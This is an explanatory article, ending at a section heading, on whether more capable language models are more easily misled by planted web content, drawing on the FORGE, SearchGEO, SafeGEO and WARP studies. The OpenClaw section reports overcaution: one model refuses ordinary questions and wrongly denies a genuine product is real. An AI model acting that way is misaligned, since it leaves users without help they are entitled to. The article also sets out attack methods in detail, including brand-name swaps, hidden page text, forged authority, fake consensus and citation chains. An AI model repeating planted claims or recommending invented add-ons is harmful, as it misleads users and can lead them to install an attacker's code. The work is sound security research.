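# Are more capable language models easier to mislead with planted or persuasive web content?

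## Planted content and the claim about capable models

A search-augmented assistant is a chatbot that looks up web pages and uses their text to write its answer. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese chatbots Doubao and DeepSeek can all work this way. Each is built on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how text continues. The model supplies the wording and some background knowledge, while the pages supply information that has changed since its training ended, such as prices and new products. People use these assistants to decide what to buy and where to eat, so sellers have a reason to write for the assistant as well as for the customer. Planted content is text that someone puts on a page so that a model will read it and repeat or act on its claim. It is an open question whether a more capable model resists such text better than a weaker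 one or is misled by it more often, and the answer most people would guess may be wrong.

### From question to recommendation

Suppose someone asks which five insulated lunch boxes are most worth buying. (The query and the brand mentioned below are invented.) The assistant passes the question to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of addresses. Software fetches the pages and drops those that fail to load or contain nothing useful. Perhaps ten remain: a forum thread, some shop listings, a magazine's comparative test, a blog post. The model receives these pages, called the evidence bundle, along with the user's question. It then ranks five products, with a line of reasons for each.

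Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, put these steps into symbols. A search engine *S* takes the query *q* and the open web *W* and returns the top *K* pages:

*E* = *S*(*q*; *W*) = {*w*₁, …, *w*ₖ}

The system joins the bundle *E* and the question into one prompt, [*E*; *q*], and the model generates a recommendation *y* whose probabilities depend on that prompt. An attacker who publishes fake pages directly changes only the web, from *W* to *W* ∪ *W*_fake. The attack succeeds when *y* is one of the attacker's brands.

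In the lunch-box case, the attacker might open a forum account and post a happy story about a brand called Tarnwick, which does not exist. A forum is user-generated content, meaning pages where any account holder can post. For Tarnwick to reach the buyer, the search engine first has to retrieve the thread so that its text gets to the model, which is called exposure. The model then has to name the brand in its answer. The fooled rate is the share of test cases in which the planted brand appears in the answer. Exposure depends largely on the search engine and on what else people have written about lunch boxes, so a fair comparison between models has to hold it fixed. Frozen replay does this by giving every model the same saved pages in the same order, with only the planted edit changed.

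### The Apollo-9 wristband

On 15 March 2026 China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, devoted part of its annual consumer rights gala to generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of writing or editing web content so that AI assistants cite or recommend it. Luo and Chen credit Aggarwal and colleagues with introducing GEO in 2024 as a benign way of improving content, but the sellers in the broadcast used it for another purpose.

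The fullest account of the demonstration in print is *315晚会曝光AI“投毒”灰产链，暴露大模型背后算法高危漏洞* by Chen (2026), a reporter at the 21st Century Business Herald. In Chen's account, an industry insider bought a GEO program on an e-commerce site and invented a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". The program wrote more than ten promotional articles, with made-up customer praise and ratings, and posted two of them. Two hours later, the insider asked a chatbot about the Apollo-9. The chatbot described the band, repeated the invented claims about its sensors and battery, and said that it suited older users and health enthusiasts. According to Huanqiu, the chatbot's source was an article that the insider had posted that morning.

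The insider then published eleven articles over three days. Chen counts eight "expert" tests, two industry rankings and one user review. This time the question was a general request for smart health wristbands, and two chatbots put the Apollo-9 high on their lists.

The general question is a much harder test. When a user asks about the Apollo-9 by name, only the attacker's pages match, but when a user asks for a good wristband, those pages have to compete with everything on the web about real wristbands and with what the model has already learned about them. Several accounts don't separate the two questions. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, reports that two models recommended the band "within hours" in reply to queries about wearable devices, and Luo and Chen give the same timing. City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* and the Herald both give three days, and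 Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) gives "within days". The slower timing is probably right, since it comes from the accounts that separate the two questions. Cheng also says the broadcaster's own reporters invented the product, while most other accounts name the insider.

The trade behind the demonstration is real. GEO sellers charge between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan for three months, according to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), and one told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a top-three place on any AI platform. The size of the trade is uncertain. The South China Morning Post's figure for 2025, cited by Jungco (2026) in *China Probe*, is about 250 million yuan. A market research firm quoted in The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) estimated almost 35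 billion, about 140 times as much, so the two figures probably measure different things.

The broadcast shows that planted content can mislead assistants in public use, but it is limited evidence about whether more capable models are easier to mislead. Jungco, citing the South China Morning Post, notes that CCTV did not name the two chatbots, so we can't tell how capable they were. It is also unclear how many chatbots were asked the general question. Jungco says that two were asked and both named the band, while Chen says only that two recommended it, so others may have been asked and not recommended it.

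The industry's replies are of little help. Cheng reports that ByteDance said its chatbot Doubao was unaffected, and that Alibaba said the same of its Qwen model's core reasoning. World Journal's *315晚會打假／AI大模型遭「投毒」 付費洗腦成灰色產業鏈* gives similar replies and one in which DeepSeek concedes some risk and speaks "as an AI model". That sounds like a chatbot answering a journalist's question, and the other replies may also have come from chatbots. The Star reported on 19 March that some users were still getting the fake wristband as a recommendation a day after the programme, but that most chatbots had since corrected their answers.

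A smaller test outside China had a similar result. Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, published a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes Germain as saying that the page took twenty minutes to write and that leading chatbots were repeating it less than a day later. The question is so odd that hardly any honest pages address it, so the test is more like asking about the Apollo-9 by name than asking for a good wristband.

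### Planted claims, hidden instructions, poisoned training data

Schneier's title points to training, which is the wrong stage of the process. Developers finish training a model before they release it, so a page published yesterday is very unlikely to have been part of that training. If a chatbot repeats the page today, it almost certainly found it by searching. The Chinese press calls the whole practice "poisoning", which invites the same mistake. In Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), Lian Yunbo, of the state research academy CAICT, recommends first asking whether the problem arose while the model was learning or while it was gathering material for an answer and acting on it. He compares the seller's work to stocking a reference room with doctored material.

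An attacker who plants false claims controls only the text of some public pages. In Luo and Chen's threat model, the attacker does not know which model will read the pages and has no access to that model, its training data, the search index or the user's question. The pages read like something a satisfied customer might write and contain no instructions to the model. When the attack works, the assistant has done the task it was given, and its answer looks like any other recommendation.

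Hidden instructions also arrive through a web page, so the attacker can have the same reach, but here the text gives the model instructions, often in a part of the page that human visitors never see. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and it succeeds when the model treats retrieved text as a command. Luo and Chen point out that such attacks typically leave traces, such as strange strings of characters or off-task answers, which defences can look for. GEO sellers do use the method, and the Herald's report lists instructions hidden in page code among "black hat" tricks. The wristband demonstration, though, used openly posted articles, so China Media Project's description of the practice as "embedding hidden instructions" does not fit it.

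An attacker poisons training data by getting samples into the text a developer uses to train a model. The effect is then stored in the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so it can appear even when the assistant hasn't searched for anything, and deleting the original page doesn't remove it. A claim planted on a web page for assistants to find lasts only as long as search engines keep finding the page, although the page could end up in a later model's training data. Luo and Chen also distinguish the poisoning of private document collections, where the attacker writes directly into the store an assistant searches and so doesn't have to compete for a place in the results.

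These distinctions matter for any claim about capability, because a model can improve against one attack but not another. Suppose a developer trains a model to ignore commands in retrieved pages, and the training works perfectly. That training wouldn't make the model doubt a warm review of Tarnwick, because the review contains no command. A buyer of lunch boxes therefore learns very little from the model's good score on hidden instructions.

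### What the claim asserts

The strong form of the claim is that susceptibility rises with capability, so more capable models repeat the planted brand more often than less capable ones when given the same evidence bundle with the same planted text. The weak form is only that capability does not protect models, so the fooled rate does not dependably fall as they improve. A flat line or a patternless scatter would refute the strong form but not the weak one, and only a dependable decline would refute both.

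The weak and strong forms of the claim are easy to confuse. Luo and Chen, whose FORGE benchmark plants fake brands in saved search results, write that bigger models "are not safer", which is the weak form. They add that the larger model within a family is often the more vulnerable, which is closer to the strong form. They also report that every model they tested was vulnerable. That finding alone supports neither form, because every model could be vulnerable even if the best ones fell for planted brands half as often as the rest.

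Prior knowledge, meaning what a model can say about a subject without retrieved pages, may protect it from planted content. A model that knows a lot about lunch boxes can fill five places with real brands, and Tarnwick will stand out as unfamiliar. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* cites Nick Koudas, a professor at the University of Toronto, as saying that unverified search results easily sway a system where it lacks expertise. But a real brand that launched after the model's training would look just as unfamiliar as a fake one, and an assistant that rejected every new name would be a poor guide to new products. A model may also fail to use the knowledge it has, as when a chatbot recommended a fitness band that supposedly used quantum entanglement, a claim that takes little physics to find suspicious.

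One reason to expect more capable models to be easier to mislead is that they make better use of what they read. Assistants search the web because their own knowledge goes out of date, so a good model should give weight to the pages it finds. A weak model may lose track of a name on the third of ten long pages, while a stronger one finds it, connects it with a similar remark on the fifth page and writes a persuasive paragraph. GEO sellers say they rely on this. One told CCTV, in the text that Huanqiu carried, that the trick is to supply a full chain of evidence, so that the model compares sources and concludes that the client's product is best. According to City News Service, the insider in the wristband demonstration also advised making the planted material plentiful and varied so that it would survive cross-checking. These sales claims don't prove anything about models, but the reasoning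 is sound as far as it goes, because comparing sources doesn't protect a model when the same person wrote them all.

Both effects can operate at once. Take cases in which exposure has already happened, let *u* be the chance that the model picks up the planted brand as a candidate, and let *r* be the chance that it then rejects it. The fooled rate is

*F* = *u*(1 − *r*)

With made-up numbers, a weaker model might have *u* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.3, which gives a fooled rate of 42%. A stronger model that is better at both reading and doubting might have *u* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.5, which gives 45%. If its *r* were 0.6 instead, the rate would drop to 36%. A modest difference in how often the stronger model rejects what it has found can therefore reverse which model is fooled more often, so the question can't be settled without measurement.

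Testing the claim requires deciding what "capable" means. It can mean size, usually the number of parameters, which are the adjustable weights inside the model. It can mean product tier, as when Google sells a fast, cheap Gemini Flash alongside a more expensive Gemini Pro. Many researchers use scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Some people mean a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate thinking before it answers. A small recent model may outscore a large old one on benchmarks, and switching on a reasoning mode changes a model's behaviour without changing its parameters. The strong claim could therefore be true of product tiers and false of size, so if a study reports results for "more capable models" without defining "capable", readers can't tell which claim it tested.

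## Are larger and more capable models fooled more often?

If the strong form of the claim is true, planted content is a case of inverse scaling, in which models do worse on a task as they get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes eleven such tasks, which McKenzie and colleagues collected through a public contest, though still larger models later did better again on some of them. For planted brands, there are two comparisons with a dozen or more models each, both from 2026. One is FORGE, the source of the claim about larger models within a family. In the other, the higher-tier model did better in every family. The two comparisons share some models, so the difference in results can't come only from the choice of models.

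### FORGE: twelve models and the same ten pages

Luo and Chen designed FORGE as a frozen replay. They chose 225 kinds of product or service, fifteen in each of fifteen categories ranging from phones and skincare to camping gear and restaurants in Shenzhen. For each kind, they wrote a Chinese query, usually asking for the five most worth buying, and sent it to a commercial search service. Software and a human checker removed unusable pages, and the first ten remaining pages became the evidence bundle. All the bundles date from April 2026.

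The default attack, which Luo and Chen call entity replacement, changes only a brand name. In each of the top three pages, they identified the most prominent real brand, had a reviewer confirm it, and replaced it with an invented one. The web address, rank and surrounding praise stay the same. For example, if three pages on lunch boxes each favour a different maker, after the edit all three favour the invented brand Tarnwick, in sentences that people wrote about real products. The attack therefore leaves no odd style for a model to notice, and it makes three sources agree when they didn't before.

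Each of the twelve models answered all 225 queries once, with output randomness set as low as possible. An answer counted as fooled if it named the fake brand, even to warn against it, but in 99% of the fooled answers the name appeared in the numbered list of recommendations. When Luo and Chen gave the models unedited pages, none of the 275 answers contained a fake name.

| Model | Weights | Fooled rate (%) | Fake brand in first place (%) |
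|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | closed | 13.3 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 20.9 | 11 |
| o4-mini | closed | 28.4 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | open | 31.1 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | open | 36.9 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 40.4 | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | open | 45.8 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | closed | 47.6 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 49.8 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 51.6 | 25 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | open | 73.3 | 45 |
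| Ministral 3 8B Reasoning | open | 73.8 | 53 |

(A model has open weights if its developer publishes them, so that anyone can run it.)

The worst model was fooled by the fake brand more than five times as often as the best, and capability explains little of that spread. Luo and Chen don't report benchmark scores for the models, so size has to be judged from product names and parameter counts, and the developers of the closed models don't publish counts. The two worst open models are small. Ministral has 8 billion parameters and GLM-4.6V-Flash has about 9 billion. But Qwen3.5-9B is about as small as GLM and did much better. Qwen3.6-27B did better still, but the rate rises to 51.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, by far the largest of the six at 1.6 trillion parameters.

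Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is hard to rank by size because it has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them to generate each token. It is somewhat larger than Qwen3.6-27B by total parameters but much smaller by the number it uses at once. Results from six models by four developers can't establish how size affects how often models are fooled, but they don't show a steady rise with size.

### The larger sibling

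Comparing models from the same developer is a better test, because they are likely to share much of their training data and method. Luo and Chen write that the larger model in a family is "often *more* vulnerable", citing Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which recommended the fake brand three times as often as Gemini 3 Flash. FORGE's breakdown by category supports this example. Pro has the higher rate in all fifteen categories, including five in which Flash never recommended the fake brand.

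The other model families don't show larger models being fooled more often. Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's larger and more expensive model, recommended the fake brand for 107 products, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 112. Their rates were identical in nine of the fifteen categories. When Luo and Chen reran two other models with different random seeds, the results moved by a few points each time, so the 2 pp gap between Opus and Sonnet is too small to distinguish from random variation.

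In the Qwen family, the larger model was clearly safer. Qwen3.6-27B had a lower rate than Qwen3.5-9B in eleven categories, the same rate in two and a higher one in two. OpenAI's two entries are not quite siblings, since o4-mini is an older and smaller reasoning model, but the more capable GPT-5.4 also did better, at 20.9% against 28.4% for o4-mini. Under the default attack, the statement about larger siblings therefore holds for one family out of three.

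The two models in each pair also have different version numbers. Luo and Chen compare Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash, Opus 4.7 with Sonnet 4.6, and Qwen3.6 with Qwen3.5. Developers may change a lot between versions, including how they train models to use retrieved pages, so even the clear Gemini result could be due to something other than size.

### Two more ways to plant the brand

FORGE includes two other attacks, which give a different result for Claude. Passage injection adds one promotional paragraph of 120 to 180 characters to the middle of the page and leaves the real brands in place. Full synthesis replaces the whole text with a review of 500 to 700 characters that praises the fake brand, and gives the page a new address on the same site. An older Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the promotional text for both. Luo and Chen again edited the top three pages, but used five products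 per category, which gives 75 answers per model for each attack. The table compares the three sibling pairs. Its last column comes from an English version of the default attack with 30 products, averaged over three categories.

| Larger model / smaller model | Entity replacement (%) | Passage injection (%) | Full synthesis (%) | Entity replacement in English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 40 / 13 | 68 / 9 | 99 / 56 | 87 / 60 |
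| Claude Opus 4.7 / Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48 / 50 | 61 / 7 | 72 / 24 | 60 / 47 |
| Qwen3.6-27B / Qwen3.5-9B | 31 / 46 | 7 / 13 | 73 / 93 | 53 / 67 |

The passage injection results are the strongest evidence in these studies for the strong form of the claim. Opus named the fake brand in 61% of answers and Sonnet in 7%, and the gap between the two Gemini models is even wider. Samples of 75 are small, but differences of more than 50 percentage points are very unlikely to be due to chance.

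Closer reading by stronger models such as Opus and Gemini Pro might explain this, but only part of it, since a single paragraph in the middle of a page is easy to overlook. Luo and Chen did not test this explanation. GPT-5.4 is presumably a close reader too, yet it never recommended the fake brand in 75 answers. The weaker models GLM-4.6V-Flash and Ministral scored 44% and 51%, which close reading is unlikely to explain.

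Passage injection (adding a paragraph) was the weakest attack for most models, with an average of 25% against 38% for entity replacement (swapping the name) on the same products. It worked better than entity replacement only for Gemini Pro and Opus. Luo and Chen suggest that the real brands left on the page pull the model back towards them. But a single paragraph also mentions the fake brand less often than a fully edited page does, and they note that their design cannot separate the two effects.

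Full synthesis, in which the whole review is invented, was by far the strongest attack, succeeding 78% of the time on average and every time on GLM. Sonnet was the exception, falling for these reviews in 24% of cases, about half its rate when only the name had changed. Luo and Chen think Sonnet probably filters out text that reads as machine-written. This is a guess about one model, but the second large comparison offers some support for it.

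Whether larger models are fooled more often depends on the model family. The larger Gemini was easier to fool than the smaller one in all four columns, while the larger Qwen was harder to fool in all four. For Claude, the effect of size depended on the attack. Someone who tested only Google's models would therefore conclude that the strong form is true, even though the results for Alibaba's Qwen models contradict it.

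### What changed in English

Luo and Chen ran the English version to check that their findings weren't specific to Chinese. It used new queries and pages about smartphones, skincare and restaurants in San Francisco, with ten products in each category. Eight of the twelve models stayed within 10 percentage points of their rate in Chinese for the matching categories. The categories also ranked in the same order, with smartphones the safest and restaurants the most exposed.

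The rate of recommending the fake brand rose by 38 pp for Gemini 3 Flash, 40 pp for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 35 pp for o4-mini. On smartphones, Flash went from recommending the fake brand for one product in fifteen to seven in ten. Flash had the lowest rate in the main table, but in English its rate was 60%, near the middle of the twelve models. GPT-5.4, Sonnet, DeepSeek V4 Pro and the two Qwen3.6 models had lower rates, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest.

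The products changed along with the language, so it isn't clear which of the two moved the rates. One product also shifts a model's average by more than 3 pp, so the 13 pp gap between Opus and Sonnet amounts to only four products. But Flash's rate rose too much for a few products to matter. A buyer who chose Flash as the safest model based on the Chinese results would have chosen badly for English pages. The gap between the two Gemini models, however, was about as wide in English as in Chinese.

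### SearchGEO: models that can search again

In FORGE, a model has to answer from the ten pages it receives. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the model run its own searches and decide when it has read enough. Its framework, SearchGEO, has 44 English questions, eleven each on health, finance, law and consumer software. Each question has a reference answer and an invented product or service that the attacker wants recommended, such as a supplement for type 2 diabetes.

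The first search in each task returned saved Google results that included the planted content. A later search with similar wording could return the planted content again, while a search for something different went to the live web and returned results without it.

SearchGEO's five attacks differ in what they falsify:

- Hidden text sits in a page's code. One version gives the model a command and the other states false evidence.
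- A false summary appears under the link in the search results, while the page itself never mentions the product.
- Forged authority is one page that looks like the work of a research institution.
- Synthetic consensus consists of three seemingly independent sources that agree.
- A citation chain starts from a false authority, which a review cites, and a forum post then cites both.

Each model was tested on 264 attacked cases, counting both versions of hidden text, and 44 clean ones as a check. The measure is stricter than FORGE's because the answer must recommend the target, not just name it. A recommendation with a caveat, such as advice to consult a doctor first, still counts.

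| Model | All attacks (%) | Forged authority (%) | Synthetic consensus (%) | Citation chain (%) | Silent drift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 22.7 | 3.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2 | 9.1 | 2.3 | 29.5 | 6.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 29.5 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.1 | 31.8 | 7.6 |
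| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5 | 18.2 | 27.3 | 29.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14.4 | 13.6 | 29.5 | 40.9 | 6.8 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4 | 25.0 | 29.5 | 45.5 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1 | 22.7 | 34.1 | 61.4 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2 | 18.2 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8 | 25.0 | 45.5 | 75.0 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4 | 27.3 | 72.7 | 65.9 | 4.9 |

Stronger models did better here, at least within families. Sonnet beat the cheaper Haiku, GPT-5.4-mini beat the smaller nano, Gemini Pro beat both Flash models, and DeepSeek V4 Pro beat V4 Flash. The DeepSeek pair is the clearest comparison of size in either study because the two models came out together in April 2026, Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash with 284 billion. Pro endorsed the target in 9.1% of attacked cases and Flash in 20.1%.

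The advantage of stronger models isn't uniform. Gemini Pro was fooled by synthetic consensus more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash. Chen and colleagues also checked whether the stronger model in a family failed only on cases that the weaker one also failed. This was true for GPT, where nano failed on both of the cases that mini failed. But 23 of Gemini Pro's 56 failures were cases that Gemini 3.5 Flash got right, and DeepSeek V4 Pro failed on five that V4 Flash passed.

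One weakness of SearchGEO is that GPT-5.4-mini wrote the planted pages and judged the answers, but was also one of the models tested, and it got nearly the best score. To check for favouritism, Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite a sample of the planted content, and at most one of mini's 308 results changed. They also had Opus judge a sample of mini's answers again, and it agreed with the original judgment on every one. A large bias in mini's favour is therefore unlikely, though nobody has repeated the whole evaluation with a different judge.

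### Why the two studies disagree

Four models appear in both FORGE and SearchGEO, and the two studies rank them in nearly opposite order. From safest to most vulnerable, the order in FORGE's main table is Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In SearchGEO it is Sonnet, DeepSeek Pro, Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash. Sonnet named the fake brand for half of all products in FORGE but never endorsed the target in SearchGEO.

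Language seems to explain part of this. In FORGE's English results, the order of the four models is Sonnet, DeepSeek Pro, Gemini Flash, Gemini Pro, the same as SearchGEO's except that the last two are swapped. The similarity could be partly luck, since there are 30 answers per model and Sonnet and DeepSeek Pro are only one answer apart.

How the attacker makes the page also matters. SearchGEO's planted sources are entirely fabricated, so the closest attack in FORGE is full synthesis, where Sonnet also had the lowest rate of the twelve models. Chen and colleagues report that Sonnet often flagged planted sources as possibly coordinated and answered from the clean ones. A real page with one name changed shows no such sign of coordination. Both studies are consistent with Sonnet being good at recognising fabricated pages but poor at doubting an unfamiliar name on a genuine one.

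The freedom to search may have helped DeepSeek V4 Pro. It ran almost five searches per case, and about 480 of its follow-up searches reached the live web and returned clean pages, compared with 34 for V4 Flash. The larger model may therefore have scored better because it read more clean pages, not because it was more sceptical of the planted ones. In FORGE, where it couldn't search further, it named the fake brand for more than half of the products. Searching doesn't explain every good score, though, because Sonnet did well with only 36 such follow-up searches in 308 cases.

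The tasks differ too. In FORGE, the model lists five products, so a fake brand can take fourth place without displacing the model's first choice. SearchGEO's questions cover topics such as diabetes and tenants' rights, where a developer has good reason to train a model to be careful. These differences make SearchGEO's percentages lower, but they don't obviously explain why the models rank in a different order.

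Chen and colleagues warn that if cheaper models resist manipulation less, users who pay less will be less safe. But in their own FORGE results, a shopper using Gemini Pro would have got worse advice than one using the cheaper Flash, in both languages and under every attack.

### Drift without endorsement

A model can decline to recommend the planted product and still give a worse answer because of it. Chen and colleagues measured this by having a judge score each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it had moved from the reference answer towards the attacker's aim. They then subtracted the same model's score on the same question with clean pages. The last column of the table above shows silent shifts, which are rises of at least 0.3 without an endorsement.

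The citation chain caused silent shifts most often, in 15% of the cases where it didn't produce an endorsement. Hidden text and false summaries caused them in fewer than 3%, and on average made the answers slightly more cautious than the clean ones.

Silent shifts offset some of the stronger models' advantage. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had 20, while their Flash counterparts had 12 or 13. If endorsements and silent shifts both count as harm, the attacks affected Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash almost equally, at 29% and 30% of cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro was still affected less often than DeepSeek's Flash model, at 17% against 25%. The gap remains wide in the Claude family, because Haiku had 24 silent shifts on top of its 33 endorsements, while Sonnet had eight silent shifts.

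### Refusing too much and trusting too much

Chen and colleagues examined whether Sonnet's perfect score came with less useful answers. They used OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that users can extend with add-ons called skills, and asked the models which skill to install for ten sensitive jobs. With clean search results, Sonnet gave no useful answer for any of the ten, and in eight it denied that OpenClaw or a way to get such a skill was genuine or safe. GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible answer every time.

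When three planted sources recommended a skill that didn't exist, the result reversed. Sonnet rejected all ten, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted all ten and supplied the command to install the invented skill, which could run an attacker's program on a real computer.

Sonnet did not refuse indiscriminately. It didn't wrongly reject anything on small sets of clean questions about another assistant and about ordinary developer tools. When Chen and colleagues changed four of the OpenClaw jobs so that the skill would only read information and not act on it, Sonnet stopped denying that the product was real, but it still withheld a useful answer in three of the four.

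GPT-5.4-mini's failure is more informative about capability. It had resisted all but two of 264 attacks in the main test, yet across three families of add-ons it accepted 17 of 18 invented skills. GPT-5.5, a newer model from the same developer, hardly did better, accepting 16. These are small numbers, and Chen and colleagues describe the probe as a study of mechanism that can't estimate how common the problem is. But GPT-5.4-mini was fooled 0.8% of the time on one set of questions and nearly 100% on another, so a ranking of models by susceptibility holds only for the kind of question used to produce it.

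### Flawed products and crowded markets

In *SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker promotes a real product that doesn't suit the buyer. The 600 cases cover six kinds of goods, including baby monitors, office chairs and air purifiers. Each case gives the model a question, a shortlist of products and a set of sources. The attacker controls one seller's page and can, for instance, leave out that a chair fails one of the buyer's requirements.

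Wen and colleagues tested three open models of 24 to 31 billion parameters, then checked a larger one, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Averaged over eight realistic attacks, the unsuitable product reached the top three in 90.9% of cases with Devstral Small 2, 79.6% with Gemma 4 31B, 78.3% with Qwen3.6-27B and 72.6% with DeepSeek. When the seller's page was truthful, the figures were between 3% and 13%. The largest model was the hardest to fool, which counts slightly against the strong form of the claim, but it was still fooled in nearly three out of four cases. The result fits the weak form much better, since a tenfold increase in size lowered the rate by 6 to 18 percentage points.

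These rates are far higher than in SearchGEO, where the same DeepSeek model endorsed the target in 20.1% of attacked cases. In SafeGEO the product is already on the shortlist, so the planted text only has to hide a defect, not introduce an unknown brand. A tendency to reject unfamiliar brands therefore doesn't protect a model here.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of a simulated market, covers a wider range of models, though older ones. AI assistants acted for customers who wanted a meal or a contractor, while other AI agents represented the businesses. The assistants searched, asked questions, received offers and paid. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two versions of Claude Sonnet and several small open models. Some businesses advertised with fake credentials, invented popularity or scare stories about rivals, and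 others embedded commands.

Bansal and colleagues also tested models in the same market without any deception. They raised the number of search results from three to a hundred and measured the customers' gain, defined as the value of a suitable purchase minus its price. That gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, although the last two models are newer. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate what it can do. All the models also had a strong tendency to take the first offer they received. Newer models are evidently not always better at picking the right option from a long, mixed list, and planted content exploits much the same weakness.

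The newest models in these studies date from spring 2026. No similar comparison seems to have been published yet for models released since July 2026, and the results for sibling models are little help in predicting how those newer models would do.

### Findings about training data and commands

People who argue that capable models are easier to mislead often cite two other results. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025), Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned more than twenty open and closed models, meaning they trained them further on a smaller set of examples, a small share of which were harmful. The larger models picked up the harmful behaviour faster, from fewer bad examples.

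That is good evidence of inverse scaling, but it concerns training, where a larger model generally learns more from each example, good or bad. Whether an assistant recommends Tarnwick depends on how it weighs a retrieved page against nine others and what it already knows, but Bowen and colleagues did not measure that.

The other result comes from BIPIA, a benchmark for embedded instructions that Yi and colleagues published in 2023. They hid commands in emails, web pages and other documents and found that more capable models tended to obey them more often. This made sense at the time, because the models best at following instructions followed them wherever they appeared, and developers had done little to teach them that a command in a retrieved page doesn't come from the user.

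Developers have since trained models to make that distinction, and the old pattern is hard to find in newer tests. When SearchGEO's hidden text gave the models a command, it succeeded in 2 of 572 cases across all thirteen models, both times with Gemini Flash models. These rates are too close to zero to show a trend in either direction. When the hidden text stated false evidence instead, it succeeded 14 times, and Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 2.3% to 18.2%. The protection has gaps. In tests by Chen and colleagues, hidden text led GPT-5.4-mini to recommend an invented OpenClaw skill in all four cases, and GPT-5.5 in three.

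Small open models may be less well protected, but commands don't seem to be what fools them. In SafeGEO, seller pages that combined text addressed to the model with eye-catching formatting got an unsuitable product into the top three in 76% to 96% of cases on the three smaller models. A one-sided comparison with no command worked about as often, in 82% to 92% of cases.

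## How planted text gets retrieved, and how much of it is needed

In FORGE, every model received the planted text because Luo and Chen had put it in the evidence bundle. An attacker who posts about Tarnwick on the open web can't count on that, because the search engine may never return the thread, or the assistant may cut the page off before the relevant sentence. The failure rate of a live assistant therefore depends on its search as well as its model.

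Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, measure the two parts separately. Their attack, WARP, targets deep-research agents, which split a question into many web searches and write a long report with sources. For each run, they record whether the planted text reached the agent (*E*, exposure) and whether the report names the planted brand (*M*, mention). Then

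Pr(*M*) = Pr(*E*) × Pr(*M* | *E*)

where Pr(*M* | *E*) is the chance of a mention once exposure has happened. The formula assumes that no report names the brand without exposure. With invented names this is a safe assumption, and Zhang and colleagues saw no exceptions. FORGE measures only Pr(*M* | *E*), because it fixes exposure at 100%.

When text was planted on the user-generated page that Co-STORM, an open-source agent, retrieved most often for each topic, the text reached the agent in 60.6% of runs. The report named the brand in the planted text in 50.6% of those runs, or about 31% of all runs. For STORM, a related agent, the text reached the agent in 76.2% of runs and the report named the brand in 48.6% of those, or 37% overall. STORM was slightly less likely to repeat what it had read, but it retrieved more than twice as many pages per question, so it named the brand more often overall.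 The overall rate for a third agent, OmniThink, was 22%. All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and differed only in the software around it, so the gaps between their overall rates don't show that one model is more gullible than another.

### The same pages for many questions

An attacker can't know how a user will phrase a question, let alone which searches an agent will run to answer it. Zhang and colleagues found that this often doesn't matter, because different questions on a topic lead to the same few pages. They gave the agents 176 questions, grouped into 11 clusters such as cancelling a Comcast subscription, choosing antivirus software or finding Mexican food. They then calculated each page's recurrence, the share of questions in a cluster for which the agent retrieved it.

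User-generated pages made up 17–23% of everything the agents retrieved, and more than half of those pages were on Reddit. For every agent, at least 10 of the 11 question clusters had a user-generated page that came up for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different product-comparison questions. The number of recurring pages varied a lot by topic. STORM had 48 on cancelling Comcast but only one on weight-loss supplements. Zhang and colleagues chose subjects on which people value advice from other users and someone could gain from manipulation, so these figures don't describe web searches in general.

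### Thirteen words in a snippet

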